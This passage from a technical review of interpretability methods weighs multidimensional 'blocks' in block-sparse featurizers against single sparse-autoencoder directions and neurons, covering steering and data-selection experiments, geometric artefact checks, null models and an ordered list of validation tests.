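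These edits also may not test the position claim. Each edit replaced the contributions of the selected units with those from the other instruction. This moves the code within a block if the same block is active for both objects, but switches one block off and another on if different blocks are active. Redirecting the robot from the mouse to the towel took only one block and succeeded in all ten trials, but the results don't show whether the code moved within a block or the active block changed. Even if the code did move within the block, the experiment tested only the two endpoints, not the geometry's predictions about points between them or about other objects in the same block.

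Other blocks in the study would allow a more precise test. In π0.5, one block's code varies with the position of the robot's hand in space, although the model receives only joint angles as input. If the model uses this block to locate the hand, changing the code to its value for a hand 5 cm further left should change the next movement by a predictable amount. This prediction remains untested because Swann and colleagues examined the code over a single episode but steered MolmoAct2 instead.

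### Using a block to choose training data

In another experiment, Swann and colleagues used a block to find the training data responsible for a behaviour. The block, in layer 9 of π0.5, was active at 56 of 81 labelled moments when the robot recovered from a failed grasp and at none of 25 successful grasps. They used the same small dataset to find the block, so these rates may be optimistic.

They searched the training data for frames where the block was strongly active, and found recoveries in 6.5% of 74,604 episodes. They then fine-tuned π0.5 without training it on the actions in those segments, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens. For comparison, they used other methods to select the same number of frames. To test recovery, they closed the robot's gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long it took to reopen. They measured success on ordinary tasks separately.

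| How the omitted frames were chosen | Time to reopen | Success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None omitted | 3.13 s | 90% |
| At random | 4.34 s | 100% |
| Similarity to labelled recoveries | 3.45 s | 100% |
| Direction separating recoveries from other frames | 5.01 s | 65% |
| Estimated influence on recovery actions | 5.74 s | 100% |
| Block | 12.93 s | 100% |

These times are averages over 15 trials per method, but the text of the same version, dated 14 October 2026, describes five trials and gives an increase from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds. The increase is about fourfold in the table and more than sevenfold in the text. Both sets of numbers support a large effect, but its size is uncertain. All the policies used the same random seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the times vary between training runs.

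The result shows that the block's activity is a good label for recovery. It doesn't test the presence claim, because nobody edited the block while the robot was acting. It doesn't test the position claim either, because the selection used only the block's norm, summed over tokens, and ignored positions within the block. Several atoms in the sparse autoencoder cover the same recovery data, and their combined activity might have selected similar frames, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

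### Controls for the position claim

Testing the position claim requires controls that change only the position within a block, keeping the block and its norm fixed. A researcher could rotate the block's code by a random angle and check whether the behaviour changes as expected for the new position. Tao and colleagues used three such rotations as a control in one of their driving simulations.

Another control experiment would test positions off the manifold. In the SDXL block for hats, for example, a researcher could compare images from the nodes of the Kohonen map with images from codes of the same norm in empty parts of the block. If the images were equally good, the curved shape of the cloud of codes would matter little for steering, even if the block as a whole represented hats.

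A fair comparison with single directions also requires equal resources. Researchers should compare an edit to a 16-dimensional block with an edit to 16 related atoms, chosen by the same search and limited to the same total change in the activation. Otherwise, the block may steer better only because it gives them more directions to change.

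## Telling a genuine concept block from an artefact

Interventions are slow, so researchers usually first judge a block by how well its codes reconstruct activations, how many dimensions the codes use and what shape they form. Three small point clouds show how these signs can mislead.

In the first cloud, the points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. In the second, a quarter of the points lie at each of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A block would look like this if it had merged two unrelated concepts that never occur together, say hot or cold on one axis and loud or quiet on the other. The third is a round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1/2 along each axis, which two independent concepts could produce.

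The circle, the cross and the Gaussian cloud each have equal variance on both axes and no correlation between the axes, so all three have stable rank 2. Every point on the circle and the cross also has norm 1. Only the circle is irreducible. The average of $x^2y^2$ distinguishes the three. On the circle, $x^2y^2 = \tfrac14\sin^2 2\theta$, which averages 1/8. On the cross, one coordinate is always zero, so the average is 0. In the Gaussian cloud, the coordinates are independent, so the average is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$.

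One measurement isn't enough, because a block's axes are arbitrary. Rotating the cross by $\varphi$ changes its average to $\tfrac14\sin^2 2\varphi$. At 22.5° this is 1/8, the same as for the circle. At 45° it is 1/4, and the two coordinates are independent, each equally likely to be 0.71 or −0.71. The cross is therefore reducible in both ways that Engels and colleagues define, because it is a mixture along one pair of axes and separable along another.

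| Cloud | Stable rank | Average of x²y² | Mixture index (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 1/8 at every rotation | 0.22 |
| Cross | 2 | between 0 and 1/4 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian | 2 | 1/4 at every rotation | 0.08 |

A value of 1/8 at every rotation doesn't prove that a cloud is a circle. Three equally common, mutually exclusive concepts on three perpendicular axes form an equilateral triangle once the average is subtracted, and a triangle gives the same result. Its high mixture index, 0.67, distinguishes it from a circle, since a thin slab can hold two of the three points. Seven evenly spaced days also count as a mixture under the strict definition, because some line passes through two of them, but their index is only 0.29. For discrete concepts, therefore, only the size of the index is informative.

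### Several concepts in one block

A block can merge unrelated features. Jerpelea and Ananthram observed up to three straight-line features in one three-dimensional block. The indices are the natural test for this. If three such features are equally common and never occur together, the mixture index is about 0.67, as for the triangle, compared with about 0.11 for points spread evenly over a sphere.

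In practice, the test can miss a multidimensional feature because it examines only two principal components at a time. In the circular features that Engels and colleagues found, the first component mostly reflected the feature's strength. The points therefore formed a cone, and the circle appeared in the second and third components, so a test of the first two would have missed it. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that the criterion is purely statistical. A network could use latitude and longitude together as one location, even if the two were independent across the places in a text. A low separability index therefore shows that a block isn't necessary to describe the data, but not that the network treats the parts separately.

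The other way to find merged concepts is to look at what activates a block. In featurizers without their full guidance, the blocks that Chang and Krutsylo selected for birds and doughnuts also responded to things such as fingers and sky. In their comparison, AI reviewers found a theme that fitted at least five of six images for 97% of the groups learned by SLiCS, but judged that only 83% of image pairs shared a specific meaning. Reviewers can nearly always find a theme broad enough to cover a mixture, so asking whether pairs share a specific meaning is the better test. Both questions used only the six strongest responses, so they would miss a second concept that activates the block more weakly.

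### One concept in two blocks

A block that holds half a concept, such as the circular part of a split helix, can pass every test for merging. A researcher has to look at other blocks to find the missing part.

Two blocks that are active together more often than chance may be halves of one split shape. If two unrelated blocks are each active on one input in 256, they should be active together on one in 65,536. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests, the halves of split shapes exceeded the chance rate, but so do many distinct concepts, such as days and months, so joint activity alone can't identify a split.

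A sharper test is whether the position in one block predicts the position in another. If one block holds the circular part of a helix and another holds its height, the height determines the angle exactly. By contrast, knowing that a text mentions Tuesday reveals little about the month. The test measures the mutual information between two blocks instead of within one. It should use the provisional codes from before selection, because selection makes the blocks compete for k places.

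Retraining also helps distinguish genuine concept blocks from artefacts. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that the blocks with only a weak match in another run were mainly those whose shapes tended to split. If some runs capture a shape in one block and others split it between two, the split version is the artefact. When Chang and Krutsylo guided blocks on the same kind of synthetic data, each assigned block recovered its shape with an R² above 0.90 in every run, which is further evidence that the failure lies in training rather than the architecture.

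Comparing runs requires a measure that ignores the choice of axes. For blocks A and B with perpendicular unit directions, one such measure is

$$\frac{\lVert D_A D_B^\top \rVert_F^2}{b},$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $b/d$ for random ones, or 0.004 for b = 3 and d = 768. A value of 0.67 at b = 3 could mean that the blocks share two dimensions and differ in the third. Changing the number of blocks G is a useful further check, but agreement across widths doesn't clear a block of being half a concept, since splitting persisted at all three widths that Jerpelea and Ananthram tried.

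### Dimensions that come from the block size

The number of dimensions a block uses may reflect the concept or just the block's size, b. A researcher can distinguish the two by comparing featurizers with different values of b, as long as they track the same concept across featurizers by matching the inputs that activate it. A concept that spans six dimensions, like the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, should take three blocks at b = 2, two at b = 3 and one at b = 6. At b = 8, two of the block's dimensions should be unrelated to the concept.

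These spare dimensions will rarely be empty, because training fits a block's dimensions to anything that reduces the error. One way to recognise them is to compare inputs with and without the concept. If the provisional code varies as much along an axis when no day of the week is present as when one is, that axis doesn't belong to the weekday concept.

Fel and colleagues report an average stable rank of about 3 for blocks of up to 16 dimensions, but this doesn't replace the test, because an average over thousands of blocks doesn't track any one concept. Chang and Krutsylo came closer when they enlarged their guided blocks from eight to twelve directions and gave both versions the same extra training. The share of object information in the assigned blocks rose by only 0.8 percentage points, so a lack of dimensions is probably not why the rest lies outside them.

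### Null models

A null-model test removes the structure of interest and repeats the analysis. If the result hardly changes, the original result was not evidence for that structure. Each null model removes a different kind of structure.

| Null model | What it preserves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Each entry of the activations shuffled across inputs | the distribution of each entry | all relations between entries |
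| Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance | averages, variances and correlations | clusters, sparsity and curves |
| A network with random weights | the inputs and the architecture | everything the network learned |
| A featurizer with frozen random directions | the network and the data | the directions the featurizer learned |

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another language model described what activates each atom, then used the description to pick out activating tokens. For the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well on the random copies as on the trained one. They were nearly useless only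 in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

This is probably because any particular word is rare in text, and a random network may pass that sparsity on. Heap and colleagues did find one clear difference. Atoms from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while atoms from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

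*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested autoencoders with frozen or constrained decoder directions on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. In the mildest version, each atom could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on description scores (0.88 against 0.90) and on changing one fact about a city without changing others. At one setting, autoencoders with fully frozen decoders were as accurate as fully trained ones at detecting a topic from one atom (0.70).

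The mild version still leaves considerable room for learning, because an atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that point. The fully frozen versions fell further behind. They explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained autoencoder, and scored roughly 0.6 on the fact-editing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. The result casts more doubt on description scores and single-atom probes, which barely differed between frozen and trained versions, than on reconstruction and editing.

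Neither study tested blocks, and Fel and colleagues don't report either control for their blocks. The frozen-direction test would be easy to run on the Grassmannian design. Its encoder reuses the decoder's directions, so once they are frozen, only the scale $\gamma$ is left to train. The baseline needs the same block size b as the featurizer under test, since larger random blocks also capture more of every activation.

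Comparison with an untrained network would be especially informative for the curve block in InceptionV1. The noise control for that block changed the block's input but kept the trained network. Rotating a drawn curve through 360° moves the image around a closed loop, and a continuous function maps a closed loop to a closed loop, so a network with random weights would produce one too. Training may have made the loop rounder, larger or easier to separate from other features, and the comparison would show by how much.

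Calendar order can help identify a genuine weekday block, because nothing in the spelling of "Tuesday" places it between "Monday" and "Wednesday". In a network with random weights and random word vectors, the seven days could appear around a circle in any order. Ignoring rotation and reflection, there are 360 possible orders, and only one matches the calendar. For 12 months there are about 20 million. Correct order is therefore strong evidence that the network learned the arrangement. It is a better test here than the range of tokens the block responds to, because even a genuine weekday block responds to only a few words. The test works only for concepts whose order is known in advance.

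### Rings made by the selection rule

The way a featurizer selects blocks can also create a ring. With G = 4,096 and k = 16, the average block is active on one input in 256. Suppose that such a block's provisional codes are the round Gaussian cloud from the opening example and that selection works like a fixed cut-off on the norm. Only codes with norms above 2.35 are then active, and 95% of these have norms below 2.92, so the active codes form a thin ring even though the original cloud was solid. Rescaled to a variance of 1/2 per axis, they have an average $x^2y^2$ of 0.128, compared with 0.125 for a perfect circle.

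Selection has thus made a separable cloud look irreducible. Rescaling every code to the same norm, a common step before plotting angles, does the same to any round cloud.

A researcher can tell the two apart by the norms of the provisional codes. In the Gaussian cloud, inputs become steadily rarer as the norm increases, with no break at the cut-off. If a concept is either clearly present or absent, its norms should fall into two groups, one near zero and one around the ring, with few in between. A concept that varies smoothly in strength may not leave such a gap. In that case, the researcher can train the same featurizer on Gaussian vectors with matching covariance and check whether its blocks contain equally thin rings.

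### Curves made by principal components

Researchers usually look at a block through its principal components, and these can turn loosely related points into a smooth curve. To see how, give each of 12 months a direction $e_1, \dots, e_{12}$, all perpendicular and of length 1, and let the activation for month $i$ be

$$x_i = e_i + e_{i+1},$$

with December followed by January. Each month shares one direction with the month before and one with the month after, and nothing with the other nine.

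The inner product of two months' activations is 2 if the months are the same, 1 if they are neighbours and 0 otherwise. This table of inner products has the same symmetry as the text statistics that Karkada and colleagues analysed, so its eigenvectors are again sine and cosine waves. A wave with $m$ cycles per year has eigenvalue $2 + 2\cos(2\pi m/12)$. Once the average is subtracted, the largest eigenvalue is 3.73, shared by the sine and cosine with one cycle. A plot of the first two principal components therefore shows the months as 12 evenly spaced points on a circle.

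That plot captures only 37% of the variation and distorts distances. In the full space, January is exactly as far from March as from July, because it shares no direction with either, but the plot puts July twice as far away. The plot shows the correct neighbours, but its flat, round shape comes from the projection.

A random walk can also produce a smooth curve, even without a cycle in the data. Suppose an activation takes a long series of random steps of equal length, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so that it never turns back or follows a low-dimensional path. Over time, the first principal component of its positions traces half a cosine wave and the second traces a full one. Since $\cos 2\varphi = 2\cos^2\varphi - 1$, plotting one against the other gives an exact parabola. Together, the two components account for 76% of the variance. Activations that drift slowly through a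 long document could produce such a curve without representing a concept.

To help tell a genuine concept block from an artefact, a researcher can report how much variation between the concept's values the plot leaves out, compare distances in the plot with distances in the full activations, and average over many unrelated documents so that drift cancels out. These checks have to use the full activations, not just the block's codes, because a block with b = 2 trained on the artificial months would tend to learn the leading plane, and all of its codes would then fit the circle.

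The months in this example also have a simple description in single directions: 12 atoms, each active in two neighbouring months.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend treating features as single directions, using a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K atomic features with nonnegative strengths, and that any 2K of the directions are safely independent, so that the strengths can be recovered from the sum. They prove that if the inputs cover the combinations of features richly enough, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active features, and a smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many active at once.

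A second theorem concerns autoencoders too small to hold every feature. With a suitable activity budget, they should recover the most common features in their training data first and add rarer ones as they grow. Even in a very small dictionary, separate entries for trees and pavements work better than one entry for "tree beside a pavement", because describing a tree in a field would then need a second entry to cancel the pavement.

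This implies that features should persist as autoencoders grow, whereas feature splitting suggests that they keep breaking up. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on two embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector. In the 4,096-atom autoencoders, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a counterpart in every larger autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components, the baseline.

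The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting will return in a large enough autoencoder. A feature for the prefix "a" followed this pattern, becoming less accurate at intermediate sizes and recovering at the largest. The drop disappeared when the smaller autoencoders had the same activity budget as the largest. Some feature splitting may therefore come from too small a budget, which is consistent with the covering argument for why single directions fragment a concept.

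Curved concepts are a hard case for this theory. If K is at least 2, it allows at most two atoms in a plane. Two atoms with nonnegative strengths cover only a wedge, so they can't represent a flat circle around zero. Three atoms can cover the cone that Engels and colleagues observed, but many different sets of three would work equally well. The uniqueness proof doesn't determine which set is correct, because it requires the atoms to occur in all combinations.

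The atomic and block accounts make different predictions about directions that vary between training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that these directions lie together in subspaces that do reappear across runs. If the atomic account is right, wider autoencoders with a suitable budget should settle on fixed directions within those subspaces. If the block account is right, the directions should keep changing while the subspaces stay the same.

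The 70% figure isn't enough to choose between them, partly because of how Peng and colleagues define a match. Two directions match if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45°. On a flat circle, every direction is within 45° of one of four evenly spaced atoms, so atoms that tile a circle arbitrarily would also appear to persist. However, a stricter count, which drops atoms with more than one possible partner, lowered the overlap between text collections only slightly, to 25–57%, so crowded circles probably account for few of the matches. The next step would be to measure persistence separately for atoms that respond to days, ages or colours, which should not persist if the block account is right.

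### The case for neurons

A more radical objection is that researchers don't need a featurizer at all. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its main evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. One famous example was a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to store a car feature among dog neurons for later use. According to Cammarata, nothing later in the network uses that combination. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer became easy to interpret.

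The essay attributes many apparent mixtures to neurons expanding what they detect during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated the strongly positive and strongly negative ends of each neuron's range separately. About 90% of these ends had one main role, 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how weak an activation the audit includes and on what counts as one thing.

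*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers on each pass increased its loss by only 2.9%. Research agents wrote a short description of each neuron. Another model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. After a neuron was removed, predictions of its strong activations, made from its description alone, repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

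The last figure is the most persuasive because it measures an effect on the model. Distinguishing a neuron's preferred text from random text is easier, and Heap and colleagues showed how well descriptions can do even on a network that has learned nothing. Tigges and colleagues also say that if single neurons had rarely played an identifiable role, the meaningful units might instead have been clusters of neurons, or directions and manifolds. All five researchers on the Tigges paper also co-wrote the paper that introduced block-sparse featurizers, so this is partly a debate within one research group.

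The two accounts often describe different parts of a network. Neurons are the inner units of a layer, each with its own nonlinear response. Most block studies examine the vectors that pass between layers, to which many neurons contribute. A network can contain both a plane in those vectors and an interpretable set of neurons that write into it, as the addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B illustrate.

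The neuron account and the block account conflict when a block combines neurons in the same layer, as the curve block in InceptionV1 does. Each curve neuron responds to its own range of orientations, so the neuron account predicts that the individual neurons are special axes. Describing them should therefore work better than describing random mixtures of the same neurons. The block account treats all rotations within the block as equivalent, so it gives no reason to expect a difference.

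Larger models offer another test. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron responds to many kinds of car in the small versions, while separate neurons respond to specific kinds in the large ones. If car were one multidimensional concept, the specific kinds should remain positions within one subspace as the model grows. If the split into separate neurons is the more accurate description, block-sparse featurizers trained on the larger versions should find the kinds of car in separate blocks or along separate axes.

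### An order for the tests

The order of the tests matters because some are meaningless until a block has passed others. For example, half a helix passes a test for irreducibility, so the search for missing parts has to come first. Testing a random sample of blocks is also more informative than testing the best-looking ones. If 1% of false blocks passed every test by luck, a featurizer with 4,096 false blocks would produce about 41 convincing examples.

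1. Retrain with other seeds and other values of G and k, and compare subspaces. It counts against the block if most runs contain nothing similar.
2. Retrain with smaller and larger b, following the same concept. It counts against the block if the number of dimensions that vary with the concept keeps growing with b.
3. Search the provisional codes of the other blocks for missing parts. The block is incomplete if the position in another block depends strongly on the position in this one and the two together form a simpler whole.
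4. Rotate the codes and look for independent or mutually exclusive parts. If some rotation separates them, the block is a bundle of smaller features. If the axes of that rotation coincide with neurons or with atoms that persist across widths, single directions are the better description.
5. Repeat the analysis with Gaussian vectors, frozen random blocks and an untrained network. A ring, rank or description score that is just as good in one of these is not evidence of a learned concept.
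6. Compare the plotted shape with distances between the full activations, using inputs that played no part in fitting the plot. The shape is an artefact of projection if the order or the distances disappear.
7. Change the position within the block while keeping its norm fixed. The case for a multidimensional concept fails if the network's behaviour ignores the change, or if random rotations have the same effect as the predicted one.
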